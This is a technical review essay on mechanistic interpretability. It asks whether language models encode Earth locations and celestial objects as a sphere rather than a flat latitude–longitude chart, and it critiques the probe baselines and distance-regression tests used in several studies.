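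| What the activations contain | Latitude | Longitude | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Globe coordinates | 0.99 | 0.56 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Latitude–longitude chart | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| Map centred on the North Pole | 0 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0 |
| Tube | 1 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Eight region labels | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Both flat maps explain about 52% of the combined variance in the three globe coordinates, although they miss different coordinates. A linear readout from any representation with two numbers per place can explain at most two-thirds, because its predictions of (x, y, z) all lie in one plane, and points spread evenly over a sphere have a third of their variance in each of three perpendicular directions. A combined R² above 0.67 would therefore show that the readout used at least three dimensions.

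It would not show that those dimensions formed a sphere. The tube is open at both ends and still scores 0.95 overall. It differs from a globe mainly in the far north and south, where meridians converge on a globe but stay apart on the tube. Tromsø in Norway and Utqiaġvik in Alaska are 176° of longitude apart, so they lie on nearly opposite sides of the tube. On a globe, the shortest route between them passes near the pole and covers only 39°. Few named places are that far north or south, so the difference has little effect on an overall score.

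### The telling coordinate

The x coordinate is the most useful of the three globe coordinates for distinguishing a globe from a latitude–longitude chart. It is positive for places within 90° of longitude of Greenwich and negative for places on the Pacific side. London has an x of 0.62, while Suva and Apia both have an x of about −0.95. On the chart, London is in the middle, and Suva and Apia are at opposite ends. A linear rule can rise or fall from one end of the chart to the other, but it cannot be high in the middle and low at both ends.

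Researchers should report R² separately for x, y and z, because a high combined score may hide a poor score for x. They should also report latitude and longitude separately, because a linear function of x, y and z can approximate latitude almost perfectly but longitude much less well.

These figures change for real cities, which are on land and mostly north of the equator. If the data leave out the third of the Earth within 60° of the 180° meridian, and places are spread evenly over the rest, the R² for longitude from globe coordinates rises from 0.56 to 0.88, because most of the places that the rule misplaced are gone. Latitude stays at 0.99. A perfect globe could therefore produce latitude and longitude scores of around 0.9, about as high as those Gurnee and Tegmark reported for their world list. The real gap in the data is smaller, since the omitted third includes Japan and most of Australia,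 but the example shows that a high longitude score is weak evidence for a flat map when the data include few places in the Pacific.

In the same example, the chart's R² for x is still 0, because the sample is still symmetrical about Greenwich. A lopsided sample is worse because the chart can then predict x well. If all the places were in the Eastern Hemisphere, x would fall steadily as longitude rose from 0° to 180°, and the chart would predict x with an R² of 9/π², or 0.91. Its R² for y would be 0, because y is highest in the middle of that range and lowest at both ends. The coordinate that can tell a sphere from a flat map is whichever one separates the middle of the sampled longitudes from their two ends.

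For any list of places, a researcher can measure the overlap by regressing the true x on the true latitude and longitude, without using the language model. If that baseline R² is 0.6, an R² of 0.7 from the activations is weak evidence of a globe, but if the baseline is 0.1, the same score shows that the activations contain something that a flat map lacks.

Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) address the same overlap in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, a study of stars and constellations. Astronomers give positions in the sky as declination, which corresponds to latitude, and right ascension, which corresponds to longitude. Declination is almost identical to its sine, and right ascension is correlated with one of the other sphere coordinates. By the calculation above, that correlation would have a magnitude of 0.75 for evenly spread objects.

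To separate the two models, Berdnikov and Liokumovich break down the squared distances between activations. Suppose a model lays x, y and z along perpendicular directions and stretches them by factors a, b and c. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance between two objects is then

a²(Δx)² + b²(Δy)² + c²(Δz)²,

where Δ stands for the difference between the objects. A regression on the squared distances for all pairs can estimate the weights a², b² and c², along with similar weights for right ascension and declination. It cannot reliably divide the credit between declination and its sine, so they add those two weights together and also compare the models without them. What remains is right ascension on one side and the two horizontal sphere coordinates on the other. A coordinate that is really present should have a positive weight, because the weight is a square.

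This test is harder to pass than a linear readout. A probe can give a faint signal a large weight, but a coordinate contributes to the distances only in proportion to its size in the activations.

### What a linear readout leaves open

The baselines assume that the activations encode location only as one simple arrangement of places. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, so they can encode many functions of position at once, including nonlinear ones. If a linear probe recovers x, y and z, the activations contain those three coordinates, but the activations for different places may still form a shape other than a sphere.

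With only the eight region labels, a probe can reach an R² of 0.75 for each of the three globe coordinates by assigning each label the average coordinates of its region, (½, ½, ½) or the same with some signs changed. That is better than any flat map can do on the three combined. With a couple of hundred compact regions of equal area, the R² would be about 0.99. Gurnee and Tegmark's concern about country labels therefore applies to globe coordinates as much as to latitude and longitude, because all the roundness may come from the probe.

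Suppose instead that no labels were involved and the activation for each place contained five numbers: latitude, longitude, x, y and z. The places would lie on a curved sheet with an edge, because Suva and Apia would be close together in every number except longitude, where they would be at opposite extremes. A flat-map probe and a globe probe would both score a perfect 1, so comparing their scores would reveal nothing about the edge.

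A linear probe can multiply the difference between two activations by no more than a fixed factor, so nearly identical activations must give nearly identical readouts. If the probe reads out x, y and z accurately, places with nearly the same activation must therefore be near each other on the Earth. Neighbouring places may still have very different activations, as they do across a tear, because the probe can map very different activations to nearly the same coordinates.

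By the same reasoning, an accurate longitude readout could in principle help tell a sphere from a flat map. If a linear probe correctly gave 178° for Suva and −172° for Apia, the model's activations for the two cities would have to differ by at least 350 divided by the length of the probe's weight vector. If the activations formed a smooth closed surface, no linear probe could give the correct longitude all the way up to the 180° meridian from both sides.

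An R² of 0.9 for longitude over the whole world does not show that the representation has a tear at the 180° meridian. Suppose that, for places spread evenly around the equator, the activations contained sin(k·lon) and cos(k·lon) for each whole number k from 1 to 6. These twelve numbers trace a closed loop with no jump. Yet a linear probe could predict longitude from the sines with an R² of (6/π²)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + 1/25 + 1/36), or 0.91. With only sin(lon) and cos(lon), the R² would be 0.61. The extra waves let the prediction follow longitude closely around most of the equator and then change steeply from one extreme to the other near 180°. A researcher looking for a tear should therefore examine the errors on either side of that meridian, because a high overall R² can hide large errors there.

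### Tests that go further

Five kinds of evidence can narrow the possibilities more than a linear readout does:

- Distances between activations should follow chord distances if the places lie on a round sphere, including in the far north and south, where a tube would keep places too far apart.
- Prominence among the top principal components makes it less likely that a probe has assembled the globe from faint signals.
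- Neighbours across the Pacific should be as close in the activations as equally near places elsewhere, and the best pairs have little else in common, such as Anadyr in Russia and Nome in Alaska, which are about 810 km apart on the Earth and 343° apart on the chart.
- Topological methods such as persistent homology, which looks for holes in a cloud of points, can test whether the places surround a hollow, as they would on a sphere but not on a flat map, a curved sheet or an open tube.
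- Intervention can test whether the model uses the shape, for example by moving an activation eastwards past 180° and checking whether the model's answers move from Fiji towards Samoa.

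## Does a globe fit place representations better than a flat map?

Three studies have tested whether language models represent places on Earth as points on a globe. All three results favour a globe over a latitude–longitude chart, but each could also come from a representation that isn't a closed surface.

### A probe for globe coordinates

The simplest test is to train a linear probe to predict x, y and z instead of latitude and longitude. *There is a globe in your LLM* (jacob_drori, 2024), a short post on the forum LessWrong, was an early example. It used Gurnee and Tegmark's world list and Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each prompt contained only a landmark's name, and the probe's input was the residual stream at the last token, 70% of the way through the layers. On the 20% of landmarks held out from training, the predicted points were on average 535 miles (861 km) from the true ones in a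 straight line through the Earth, roughly the distance from Paris to Berlin.

If the landmarks were spread evenly over the Earth, no flat map could do nearly as well. Its predictions would all lie on one plane, and points on a sphere are on average at least half a radius from any plane, so the mean error would be at least 1,980 miles. The minimum would be lower for the real landmarks, which are concentrated in Europe and North America, because a plane can pass fairly close to both. jacob_drori doesn't report that minimum.

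The same post includes a flat atlas, made with a latitude and longitude probe on the same model. Both readouts worked, so their success doesn't show which shape fits better.

### What a list of countries would score

Before fitting the probes, jacob_drori asked the model which country each landmark was in and removed the ones it got wrong, about 7,000 of the 40,000. This sensibly left out places the model doesn't know, but it also left only landmarks whose country the model could name. A probe might therefore have done well by reading off the country and predicting its center.

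We can estimate how well that would work. If places are spread evenly over a round country of area A, their mean distance from its centre is two-thirds of its radius, or (2/3)√(A/π). Treating four real countries as round gives these errors:

| Country | Area (million km²) | Mean error (km) | Mean error (miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 0.24 | 184 | 114 |
| France | 0.55 | 279 | 173 |
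| India | 3.29 | 682 | 424 |
| United States without Alaska and Hawaii | 8.08 | 1,069 | 664 |

The error reaches 535 miles only in countries of at least about 5.2 million km², and there are just six of these: Russia, Canada, China, the United States, Brazil and Australia. The formula underestimates the error for long countries such as Chile. Even so, if half the landmarks were in the contiguous United States and half in France, the mean error would be about 419 miles. A probe that used only each landmark's country would probably match or beat the published result.

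Barenholtz's country-only baseline for latitude and longitude beat every Llama-2 probe, which suggests the same thing. To show that a globe probe captures more than which country a place is in, a researcher would have to check that it also orders places correctly within each country.

In a related objection, two readers of jacob_drori's post pointed out that far simpler models, built from word associations, also yield rough maps of the world. Barenholtz later measured this for latitude and longitude, and it probably holds for x, y and z too. If so, the globe would be a less surprising property of the activations, though no less real.

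### Four shapes compared by distance

Tiblias and colleagues compared the flat map with three other shapes directly. Their method, supervised multi-dimensional scaling (SMDS), is the one that found a circle for calendar dates. For places it works as follows:

1. Choose a shape and calculate the distance it implies between every pair of cities.
2. Construct positions in three dimensions that reproduce those distances as well as possible. The standard recipe squares the distances, subtracts the row and column means of the resulting table, adds back the overall mean and multiplies by −½. The leading eigenvectors of that table, scaled by the square roots of their eigenvalues, give the positions.
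3. Fit a linear map W from the activations to these positions.
4. Apply W to held-out cities and calculate the stress, S = Σ(‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σdᵢⱼ², where xᵢ is a city's activation, dᵢⱼ is the distance from step 1 and the sums run over all pairs.

A stress of 0 means that every distance matches. Tiblias and colleagues report −log S, so higher scores are better.

Tiblias and colleagues tested four shapes, which were a flat map with distances in latitude and longitude, a cylinder with latitude as its height, a sphere with chord distances, and a shape defined only by great-circle distances. They wrote 2,000 prompts. Each lists where three people live, for example Luke in Boston, William in Toronto and Michael in Cancún, and ends with "The person who lives closest to Luke is". They took the cities from a commercial database and kept only prominent ones, except in the United States and Canada,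 where they included any city with more than 10,000 inhabitants. They sampled the cities evenly by location.

The published scores are for activations at the last token of the reference city, which is Boston in this example:

| Model | Flat map | Cylinder | Great-circle | Sphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 1.931 | 2.071 | 2.118 | 2.285 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 1.768 | 1.906 | 1.975 | 2.135 |
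| Gemma-2-2b-it | 1.947 | 2.070 | 2.073 | 2.248 |

The sphere fits best and the flat map worst in all three models, which come from three different companies. If the logarithms are natural, the sphere's stress is 26% to 31% lower than the flat map's. For Llama, the sphere's typical error in a distance is about 32% of the typical distance, compared with about 38% for the flat map.

In both of the paper's example prompts for this task, the reference city comes first. At the token for Boston, the model has read only that Luke lives there, so its activation can't depend on the other cities or the question. The scores therefore measure how the model encodes a city's location when it reads the name, before it compares any distances. The models were also poor at the comparison, naming the right person in 49% to 55% of prompts, while choosing at random between the other two people would give 50%.

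### The sphere test is a linear probe

The sphere test uses essentially the same fitting step as jacob_drori's, though the two tests look quite different. Chord distances are straight-line distances between points (x, y, z), so step 2 reproduces those coordinates exactly, apart from a shift and a rotation. Step 3 is then a linear regression from activations to x, y and z. Rotating the regression's targets rotates its predictions without changing the distances between them. Likewise, the flat-map test is a linear probe for latitude and longitude. Tiblias and colleagues describe SMDS as closely related to probes.

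The limits of linear readouts apply to SMDS too. It ignores every direction in the activations outside its chosen projection, so a sheet torn along the Pacific or a set of features for small regions could also pass the sphere test.

Karkada and colleagues expect places to form a curved sheet with an edge. SMDS could not have picked this shape because it ranks only the shapes that the researcher supplies, and this was not one of the four candidates.

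SMDS adds a distance-based score to an ordinary probe, so researchers can compare shapes that have different numbers of coordinates. But the comparison is fair only if a given stress value means the same thing for every shape.

### How much the sphere's lead means

The baseline for stress depends on the shape. If the predicted positions formed the right shape but the cities were shuffled randomly among them, the expected stress would be 2(1 − m²/q), where m is the mean distance between two places and q is the mean squared distance. For places spread evenly on a sphere of radius 1, the mean chord is 4/3 and the mean squared chord is 2, so the stress S is 2/9 and −log S is 1.50. For the latitude–longitude chart in radians, m is about 2.38 and q is about 7.51, so the stress is 0.50 and −log S is only 0.70.

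With no geographical information, the sphere would therefore lead the flat map by 0.8, more than twice the lead of 0.30 to 0.37 that Tiblias and colleagues found. Random predictions are less wrong on the sphere because most pairs of places on it are about equally far apart in a straight line, while distances on the flat chart vary more.

The controls for dates show the same effect. Tiblias and colleagues shuffled the dates and fitted a circle again. The formula predicts a score of 0.97, and they got between 0.81 and 1.00 in the three models, well above 0. They list no shuffled control for cities.

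This does not reverse the result. The baselines assume evenly spread places, and the actual city list would shift them. They also matter less as the fit improves, and a model with a perfect flat map would have almost no stress on the flat-map test. But a stress of 0.10 to 0.17 is high enough that part of the sphere's lead could come from the way stress is calculated. Scoring each shape on shuffled data for the same cities would show how much.

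The comparison with great-circle distances is even less informative, because no arrangement in three dimensions can match them exactly. For evenly spread places, the procedure in step 2 turns these distances into a sphere with a radius of 1.36 instead of 1. The great-circle test therefore fits an enlarged copy of the globe used in the sphere test, then compares straight-line distances through it with distances along the Earth's surface. Even with perfect predictions, the stress would be 0.026. The great-circle shape's stress is only 0.018 to 0.021 higher than the sphere's, so this error alone could account for the difference.

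Much of the globe's disadvantage comes from the enlargement. Smelser, Miller and Kobourov (2024) point out that enlarging or shrinking a picture uniformly changes this kind of stress but not the picture's shape. Shrinking the enlarged globe by 11% would cut the minimum stress from 0.026 to 0.010. Miller, Huroyan and Kobourov avoid the problem by placing points on a sphere and measuring distances along its surface. They use this method to lay out 30 cities from their pairwise distances. Nobody appears to have applied it to a language model's activations.

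The cylinder is a better comparison for the sphere, because it also wraps around the Earth and differs from the sphere mainly near the poles. It scores 0.18 to 0.23 lower than the sphere, but its score depends on its height relative to its width, and a different height might fit better. The flat map is also only one of many possible ones. It treats a degree of longitude as equally long everywhere, although a degree at 60° N is half as long as one at the equator. A map with less distortion might have scored closer to the sphere.

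The city scores have no error bars. UKP Lab's *SMDS by Shape Wizards*, the guide to the method's software, warns that an average over cross-validation runs does not establish that one shape is statistically better than another. For dates and times, Tiblias and colleagues repeated the fits on 500 random resamples, and the standard errors were mostly 0.02 or less. If the errors for cities are similar, leads of 0.16 or more are not due to chance, especially as the results are consistent across all three models. The comparison would still have unequal baselines.

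Tiblias and colleagues also suggest that a model may have several valid geometries for one concept and use different ones for different tasks. A model could then contain both a sphere and a flat map, and a ranking of shapes would show which was more accurate or easier to read out.

### Noise experiments on dates and times

Tiblias and colleagues tested whether models use the directions that SMDS finds, but only for dates and times. In the first layer of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, they added random noise along those directions to the activation at the last token of a date or time. The model's accuracy on questions such as who did something first fell steadily as the noise grew, even when the noise covered only two of the 3,072 dimensions. The same noise in randomly chosen directions had no detectable effect until it covered about 100 dimensions.

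These experiments are good evidence that the model relies on those directions for dates, but weaker evidence about the shape the dates form. Noise along those directions would blur the date whether the dates lay on a circle, on a line or in clusters. A test of the circle would move an activation around it and check that the model's answer changed to match, as Engels and colleagues did with months.

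A second line of evidence was the rank correlation between how well a shape fitted and how often the model answered correctly. It was 0.51 across the three Llama models that performed above chance, but −0.03 across Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen and Gemma, the models used for cities. A model can therefore have a clear geometry and still answer badly, as all three city models did when asked who lived closest.

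### Longitude across the Pacific

The third study, *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues, 2026), tests the part of the world where a globe and a latitude–longitude chart differ most. It uses embedding models, which turn a piece of text into one list of numbers for uses such as search. The researchers had no access to the residual stream, so the results apply to the models' final output and not their internal activations.

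Their method needs very little training data. They choose a few pairs of seed places at opposite extremes, subtract one vector in each pair from the other, and add up the differences to get an axis. A place's score is the cosine similarity between its vector and the axis. They compare the order of the scores with the true order using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of places in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. With two seed pairs and Google's text-embedding-004, τ was 0.615 for latitude and 0.795 for longitude on a list of famous places. The Statue of Liberty landed far from New York, perhaps because it has replicas all over the world.

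To test whether longitude wraps around, Feuerstein and colleagues took the populated places with more than 2.5 million page views from Gurnee and Tegmark's list and divided them into three arcs. The last column shows what a flat map would give if each arc's axis ran from one end of the arc to the other.

| Arc, going east | Width | Kendall's τ | Pearson's r | τ for a flat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
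| Manhattan to Budapest | 93° | 0.788 | 0.79 | 1 |
| Budapest to Tokyo | 121° | 0.451 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Tokyo to Manhattan | 146° | 0.848 | 0.931 | about 0 or negative |

Five cities on the Pacific arc show why the flat map fails there. On a flat map, Tokyo is near the right edge and Manhattan is left of centre, so an axis from Tokyo to Manhattan points west. The table gives each city's position along that axis, followed by its cosine similarity to the corresponding axis on a globe.

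| City, going east | Flat map (degrees west) | Globe (cosine similarity) |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | −140 | −0.75 |
| Auckland | −175 | −0.53 |
| Honolulu | 158 | −0.17 |
| Los Angeles | 118 | 0.42 |
| Manhattan | 74 | 0.75 |

The globe puts all five in the right order. The flat map correctly puts Tokyo and Auckland before the other three, but it reverses the order within each group. Six of the ten pairs are right and four are wrong, so τ is 0.2. For a long list of places, if a is the share that lie between Tokyo and the 180° meridian, τ is −(1 − 2a)². That is 0 if each side of the meridian has half the places and −0.64 if one side has 90% of them.

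A τ of 0.848 is therefore strong evidence against a flat map, provided that each arc had its own axis. Feuerstein and colleagues do not list the seeds for the arcs, but they usually take them from opposite extremes, and they say they did not start from the lowest longitude here. If they had used a single west-to-east axis for the whole world, a flat map would score +(1 − 2a)² on the Pacific arc, where a is the share of places on the Asian side of the meridian. That score could reach 0.85 if a were only 4%, which is possible because American towns dominate the list.

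Country names are another possible explanation. The texts included them, as in "Manhattan, United States", so an axis from Tokyo to Manhattan is partly an axis from Japan to the United States. Suppose the model put countries in the right order but the places within each country in random order. If one country supplied a share s of the places, τ would be at most about 1 − s², since s² of all pairs would be within that country. This limit falls below 0.848 once s passes 39%. The United States probably supplies more than that on this arc, in which case the embeddings must also order American places from west to east. That order could be coarse, since seven equally large regions in the right order, with places shuffled inside each, would give a τ of 0.86.

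Feuerstein and colleagues conclude cautiously that the model may represent longitude as a circle. This conclusion depends on all three arcs, which join end to end. If places run in order from Manhattan to Budapest, from Budapest to Tokyo and from Tokyo back to Manhattan, they seem to go all the way round. But the order on the arc from Budapest to Tokyo is weak, and a flat map and a circle would both predict a much higher τ there. Feuerstein and colleagues suspect the cities on that arc are too close together.

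A high τ also can't show that the circle is closed. Suppose longitude follows a horseshoe, a 300° arc with a 60° gap at the 180° meridian. A straight axis from Tokyo to Manhattan would still put the places on either side of the gap in almost exactly the right order. Kendall's τ depends only on order, so the size of the gap between Auckland and Honolulu wouldn't affect it. The result supports their broader claim that longitude is not linear, but an open curve would explain it as well as a circle. They plan to test a circular projection next.

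### Other recent work on places

Several other papers from 2026 study places without comparing a globe to a flat map. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) finds a group of features in Mistral 7B that respond to cities, countries and continents, and plots 3,552 cities by their first two principal components. A two-dimensional plot can't show a sphere without folding or tearing it. Each prompt named the city's country and continent, so some of the grouping in the plot may come from the prompt.

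*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) instead trains models on a world that is flat by design. This world contains 5,075 real cities with more than 100,000 people and 100 invented ones in the Atlantic, all with coordinates proportional to longitude and latitude. The flat design makes linear probing simple, but the experiment can't show which shape a model would learn from ordinary text.

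Chu and colleagues grouped activations for locations in London and Los Angeles without giving the clustering algorithm any coordinates. Before extra training, the groups formed only faint horizontal and vertical bands, which the coordinates in the prompts probably produced. Even a clearer map could not have shown whether the representation was a globe or a flat map at this scale, because the Earth's surface rises only about 50 metres above a straight line between two points 50 km apart.

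A better comparison for the whole Earth would be the regression on squared distances that Berdnikov and Liokumovich used for the night sky, because it fits both sets of coordinates at once and neither shape gains an advantage from its own baseline. No one seems to have published such a regression for cities.

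## Is there a clearer case of a sphere in a language model?

Berdnikov and Liokumovich ran that regression on the night sky in July 2026. From the Earth, the sky looks like the inside of a sphere, with declination as its latitude and right ascension as its longitude. Right ascension runs from 0° to 360°, so a flat chart of the two has an edge where it jumps back to 0°. In six of the seven models they tested, they could read positions on a sphere from the activations, and they found no trace of the chart's distinctive coordinate. This is the most careful comparison of the two shapes so far. The sphere becomes prominent only with the right kind of prompt, however.

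### Asking what lies near a star

The test covers 188 objects: the 85 stars of magnitude 2.5 or brighter (lower numbers mean brighter stars), all 88 official constellations, and 15 galaxies, nebulae and star clusters. A constellation is a region, so Berdnikov and Liokumovich used the centre of its area as its position. Another choice of centre would have changed the results little, because constellations typically have a radius of 10° to 15° and the readout's errors are at least about that large.

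Each object appears in 25 prompts, which makes 4,700 in all. Typical ones are "in star atlases X lies close to" and "the closest constellation to X is", with the object's name in place of X. None mentions coordinates. An earlier, more varied list of prompts worked less well, so Berdnikov and Liokumovich kept only prompts that are about immediate neighbours and clearly refer to the night sky. Their scores therefore come from prompts chosen because they worked better.

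Berdnikov and Liokumovich used open models from five companies, ranging from 32 to 235 billion parameters. For each prompt, they saved the residual stream at the last token, where the model has processed the whole question and is about to name a neighbour. Gurnee and Tegmark had instead read activations at the end of the place name.

### A readout from eight components

At every layer, Berdnikov and Liokumovich computed the principal components of the activations and fitted a linear regression from the first four or eight to each object's position (x, y, z) on a unit sphere. They predicted each object's position using a regression fitted on the other 187. In six models, R² reached 0.65 to 0.85 in the best layers, and the median angular error fell to between 12° and 21°.

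A fist held at arm's length covers about 10° of sky, so the readout gives the right part of the sky but often the wrong constellation. On the Earth, an error of 12° would be about 1,330 km, which is larger than the 758 km median error of Barenholtz's latitude and longitude probe. But that probe used all 4,096 numbers in the residual stream. The sky regression uses eight components, so it has only nine adjustable numbers for each coordinate, including the constant, and little capacity to memorise the data or combine faint signals into a sphere.

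Leaving out one star at a time is a weak safeguard on its own. When Betelgeuse is left out of the fit, Orion itself, the Orion Nebula and several other bright stars in Orion remain, so a representation that only labelled each star with its constellation could still locate Betelgeuse. But if the labels carried no information about which constellations are close together, they would all be equally far apart, and eight dimensions have room for at most nine such points. A readout that could place objects at only nine spots on an evenly filled sky would have a median error of at least 27°, because nine circles must have that radius to cover half the sky. The actual errors are smaller, so the top components must arrange the regions of the sky relative to one another as well as distinguish them.

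The scores are also too high for a flat chart. At their best layers, all six models score above the 52% that a flat chart would explain if the objects were evenly spread, and the best models score above 67%, the limit for any representation with two numbers per object.

In the early layers, the signal is weak and spread across many components. It strengthens with depth and moves into the top eight components. In many models, the only stronger direction is one that separates stars from constellations, so the sphere is mostly in the second to fourth components. In Mistral Large 2, prompts containing the word "constellation" or "star" produced activations in the matching group, regardless of which object they were about.

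The activation at the last token therefore reflects the expected type of answer as well as the object. The sphere may also partly reflect expected answers. Rigel and Betelgeuse are close together in the sky, but they also share many neighbours, so questions about them have similar answers. Berdnikov and Liokumovich leave open whether the sphere's directions line up with those that determine the next word.

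### Which coordinates explain the distances?

The readout alone can't settle which shape is present, because the coordinates of the two shapes overlap. For the distance regression, Berdnikov and Liokumovich averaged each object's activations over the 25 prompts, kept the top eight components and calculated the squared distance D between every pair of objects. They then fitted

D = a(Δx)² + b(Δy)² + c(Δz)² + p(ΔRA)² + q(ΔDec)² + error.

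Here x and y are the horizontal coordinates on the sphere, z is the sine of declination, RA and Dec are right ascension and declination, and Δ is the difference between the two objects. Every coordinate was rescaled to a variance of 1 to make the weights comparable.

Three stars show how the sphere and the chart differ. Alpheratz and Scheat are two corners of the Great Square of Pegasus, 14° apart in the sky. Their right ascensions are 2° and 346°, so the edge of the chart runs between them. Denebola, in Leo, has a right ascension of 177° and is 136° from Alpheratz. On the sphere, the squared distance from Alpheratz to Scheat is about 1/56 of the squared distance from Alpheratz to Denebola. In right ascension alone, the squared distance to Scheat is nearly four times the squared distance to Denebola. If the chart contributed to the arrangement of the activations, pairs like Alpheratz and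 Scheat would be further apart than they would be on a sphere, and p would be positive.

Berdnikov and Liokumovich left out the constellations that straddle the 0° line because they have no single place on the chart. They also left out the two ambiguous north–south weights, c and q, leaving a + b for the sphere and p for the chart. In the top eight components, a + b remained clearly positive, while p was zero or negative.

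A squared length can't be negative, so a negative p means that the real distances don't follow the formula exactly. Storan and colleagues later reanalysed the same data using spherical harmonics and found further wave patterns that the formula omits. The formula also has no constant term, so differences between objects that are unrelated to position would raise the weights. For evenly spread objects, they would raise a and b more than p. The chart's zero weight is therefore stronger evidence than the sphere's positive weights.

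The result covers only the top eight components, so lower ones could still contain a flat chart. Berdnikov and Liokumovich focused on the top eight because fitting right ascension and declination directly gave mostly the same directions as fitting the sphere.

### A sphere, a tube or a map in depth

A tube, with declination along it and right ascension around it, would have passed the distance test too. If objects were evenly spread and a model arranged them in a perfect tube, p would be only about 8% of a + b, which noise could easily hide.

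A tube is also a realistic possibility. Stargazing guides often group constellations by hemisphere and by the season when they are visible in the evening, which depends on right ascension. A model that combined a circle of seasons, like the circle of months, with a line from north to south would arrange the constellations in a tube.

A sphere and a tube differ most near the celestial poles. About 13% of a sphere's surface lies within 30° of a pole, so about 25 of the 188 objects would be there if they were evenly spread. The data could therefore help distinguish the two shapes, but Berdnikov and Liokumovich report no such test.

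Berdnikov and Liokumovich checked whether the models place stars at their true distances in space instead of on a sphere around the Earth. The distances to these stars span about three orders of magnitude, so a model would have to compress them. They projected the activations onto the three directions of the sphere and tested whether more distant stars lay further from the centre. The correlations were weak and differed between models, and only Llama-3.3's was significant, though barely. This check could detect a map that stretched the sphere outwards with distance, but not one that stored distance along a separate direction.

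Different types of object lay at different distances from the centre, with constellations further out than stars, so the points do not form a single clean shell. Frequently mentioned objects were slightly closer in, and this was especially true of constellations.

### The sphere depends on the prompt

Berdnikov and Liokumovich repeated the test with 25 more general prompts, such as "the temperature of X is" and "in mythology, X represents". The R² from the top eight components was close to 0. With 32 components, a weak signal appeared but faded in later layers.

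Gurnee and Tegmark found no such dependence for places on the Earth. Their scores barely changed when the prompt asked for a latitude and longitude. The two results are compatible because they come from different tokens. A model may represent a star's position at the tokens of the star's name and carry it forward to the last token only when the question requires it. Berdnikov and Liokumovich report no scores for the name itself, so their experiment can't show whether this happens. They also looked only at the top components, while Gurnee and Tegmark's probes could use weak signals in any direction.

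Tiblias and colleagues had already found that a question can change the shape dates form at a prompt's last token. They gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct the same statements about people's birthdays with different endings. When the prompt asked who was born first, the dates formed a circle at the last token. When it asked who was born in a particular season, they formed separate clusters. The prompts were identical up to and including the date, because the question came after it. A model may likewise produce the sky sphere for questions about nearness, in which case generic prompts would be the wrong place to look for it.

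### Knowing the coordinates without a clear sphere

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is the exception among the seven models, with a much lower readout score than models of similar size. When Berdnikov and Liokumovich asked it directly for right ascension and declination, it placed more than 70% of the objects within 1° of their true positions, so the low score is not due to a lack of information about the sky. The other models that can reason before answering did about as well on the 100 objects that are not constellations, although the results leave out some obscure stars on which a model used up its reasoning budget.

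The format of the prompts doesn't seem to explain the low readout score. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b on text in a special conversation format, so the bare prompts may have been unlike its training text, but wrapping them in that format lowered the score even further.

Storan and colleagues later fitted a regression from 16 components to the same data, averaged over prompts. Their scores are higher partly because they held out no objects. The table lists the scores with each model's size. Four of the models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

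| Model | Parameters (billions) | Used per token (billions) | R² from 16 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 32 | 32 | 0.865 |
| Llama-3.3 | 70 | 70 | 0.898 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 106 | 12 | 0.904 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 | 5 | 0.634 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 123 | 123 | 0.905 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 141 | 39 | 0.836 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 22 | 0.928 |

Sixteen random numbers per object would score about 0.09 on such a regression, so gpt-oss-120b's 0.634 is far above chance. At the last token, the model has a good deal of information about the objects' positions, but in a fainter or noisier form than the other models. It also uses the fewest parameters per token, though no one has tested whether that explains the difference.

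Even in the other models, the readout is at least ten times less accurate than many of the answers. A model that gives a star's position to within 1° can't be relying only on a sphere with errors of 12° or more. It may recall the coordinates as text or have finer information outside the top components. Berdnikov and Liokumovich list the sphere's role as an open question.

### Is it the first curved surface?

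Berdnikov and Liokumovich say the sky sphere is, to their knowledge, the first irreducible curved feature manifold of more than one dimension. Two earlier results, which they do not cite, gave evidence for curved surfaces. jacob_drori read globe coordinates from a model in 2024, and Tiblias and colleagues found in October 2025 that a sphere fitted cities better than a flat map did.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (April 2026), Bhalla, Fel and colleagues plotted colours from Llama-3.1-8B and found them on a paraboloid, an open, bowl-shaped surface. Hue runs around the bowl, and lightness is the other dimension. The researchers also moved activations step by step between the average positions of different values of a concept. In tasks such as naming a colour from its numerical code, the model's answers changed smoothly along the way. The sky study has no such intervention,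 but it goes beyond the earlier work with a direct test in which a flat chart and a sphere could both have received weight.

Irreducibility is harder to establish. Engels and colleagues measure how close a feature comes to being reducible by finding the rotation that leaves the least shared information between its parts. Unlike a sphere, a tube splits into independent parts, because it represents declination as a line and right ascension as a circle, and the two are independent on an evenly covered sky. The claim of irreducibility therefore depends on the feature being a sphere rather than a tube, and the distance regression barely distinguishes the two. Berdnikov and Liokumovich do not report Engels and colleagues' measure.

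### From the sky to the Earth

The sky results show that a language model can arrange objects without a break at the edge of the usual chart, even though astronomical catalogues give positions in that chart's coordinates. This makes it more plausible that a model arranges places on a globe, because geographical databases likewise list latitude and longitude. But the Earth is a harder case for both the model and the researcher.

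Constellations cover the whole sky, including the poles, while cities leave the oceans and polar regions almost empty. Storan and colleagues describe the spread of their 188 objects as only "lightly" uneven. The 0° line of right ascension passes through well-known constellations, with bright stars on either side. The 180° meridian runs mostly through the Pacific, so there are few places to show whether the two sides join, and probably fewer texts that mention places on both sides. A model could therefore represent the sky as closed but the Earth with a gap at the 180° meridian.

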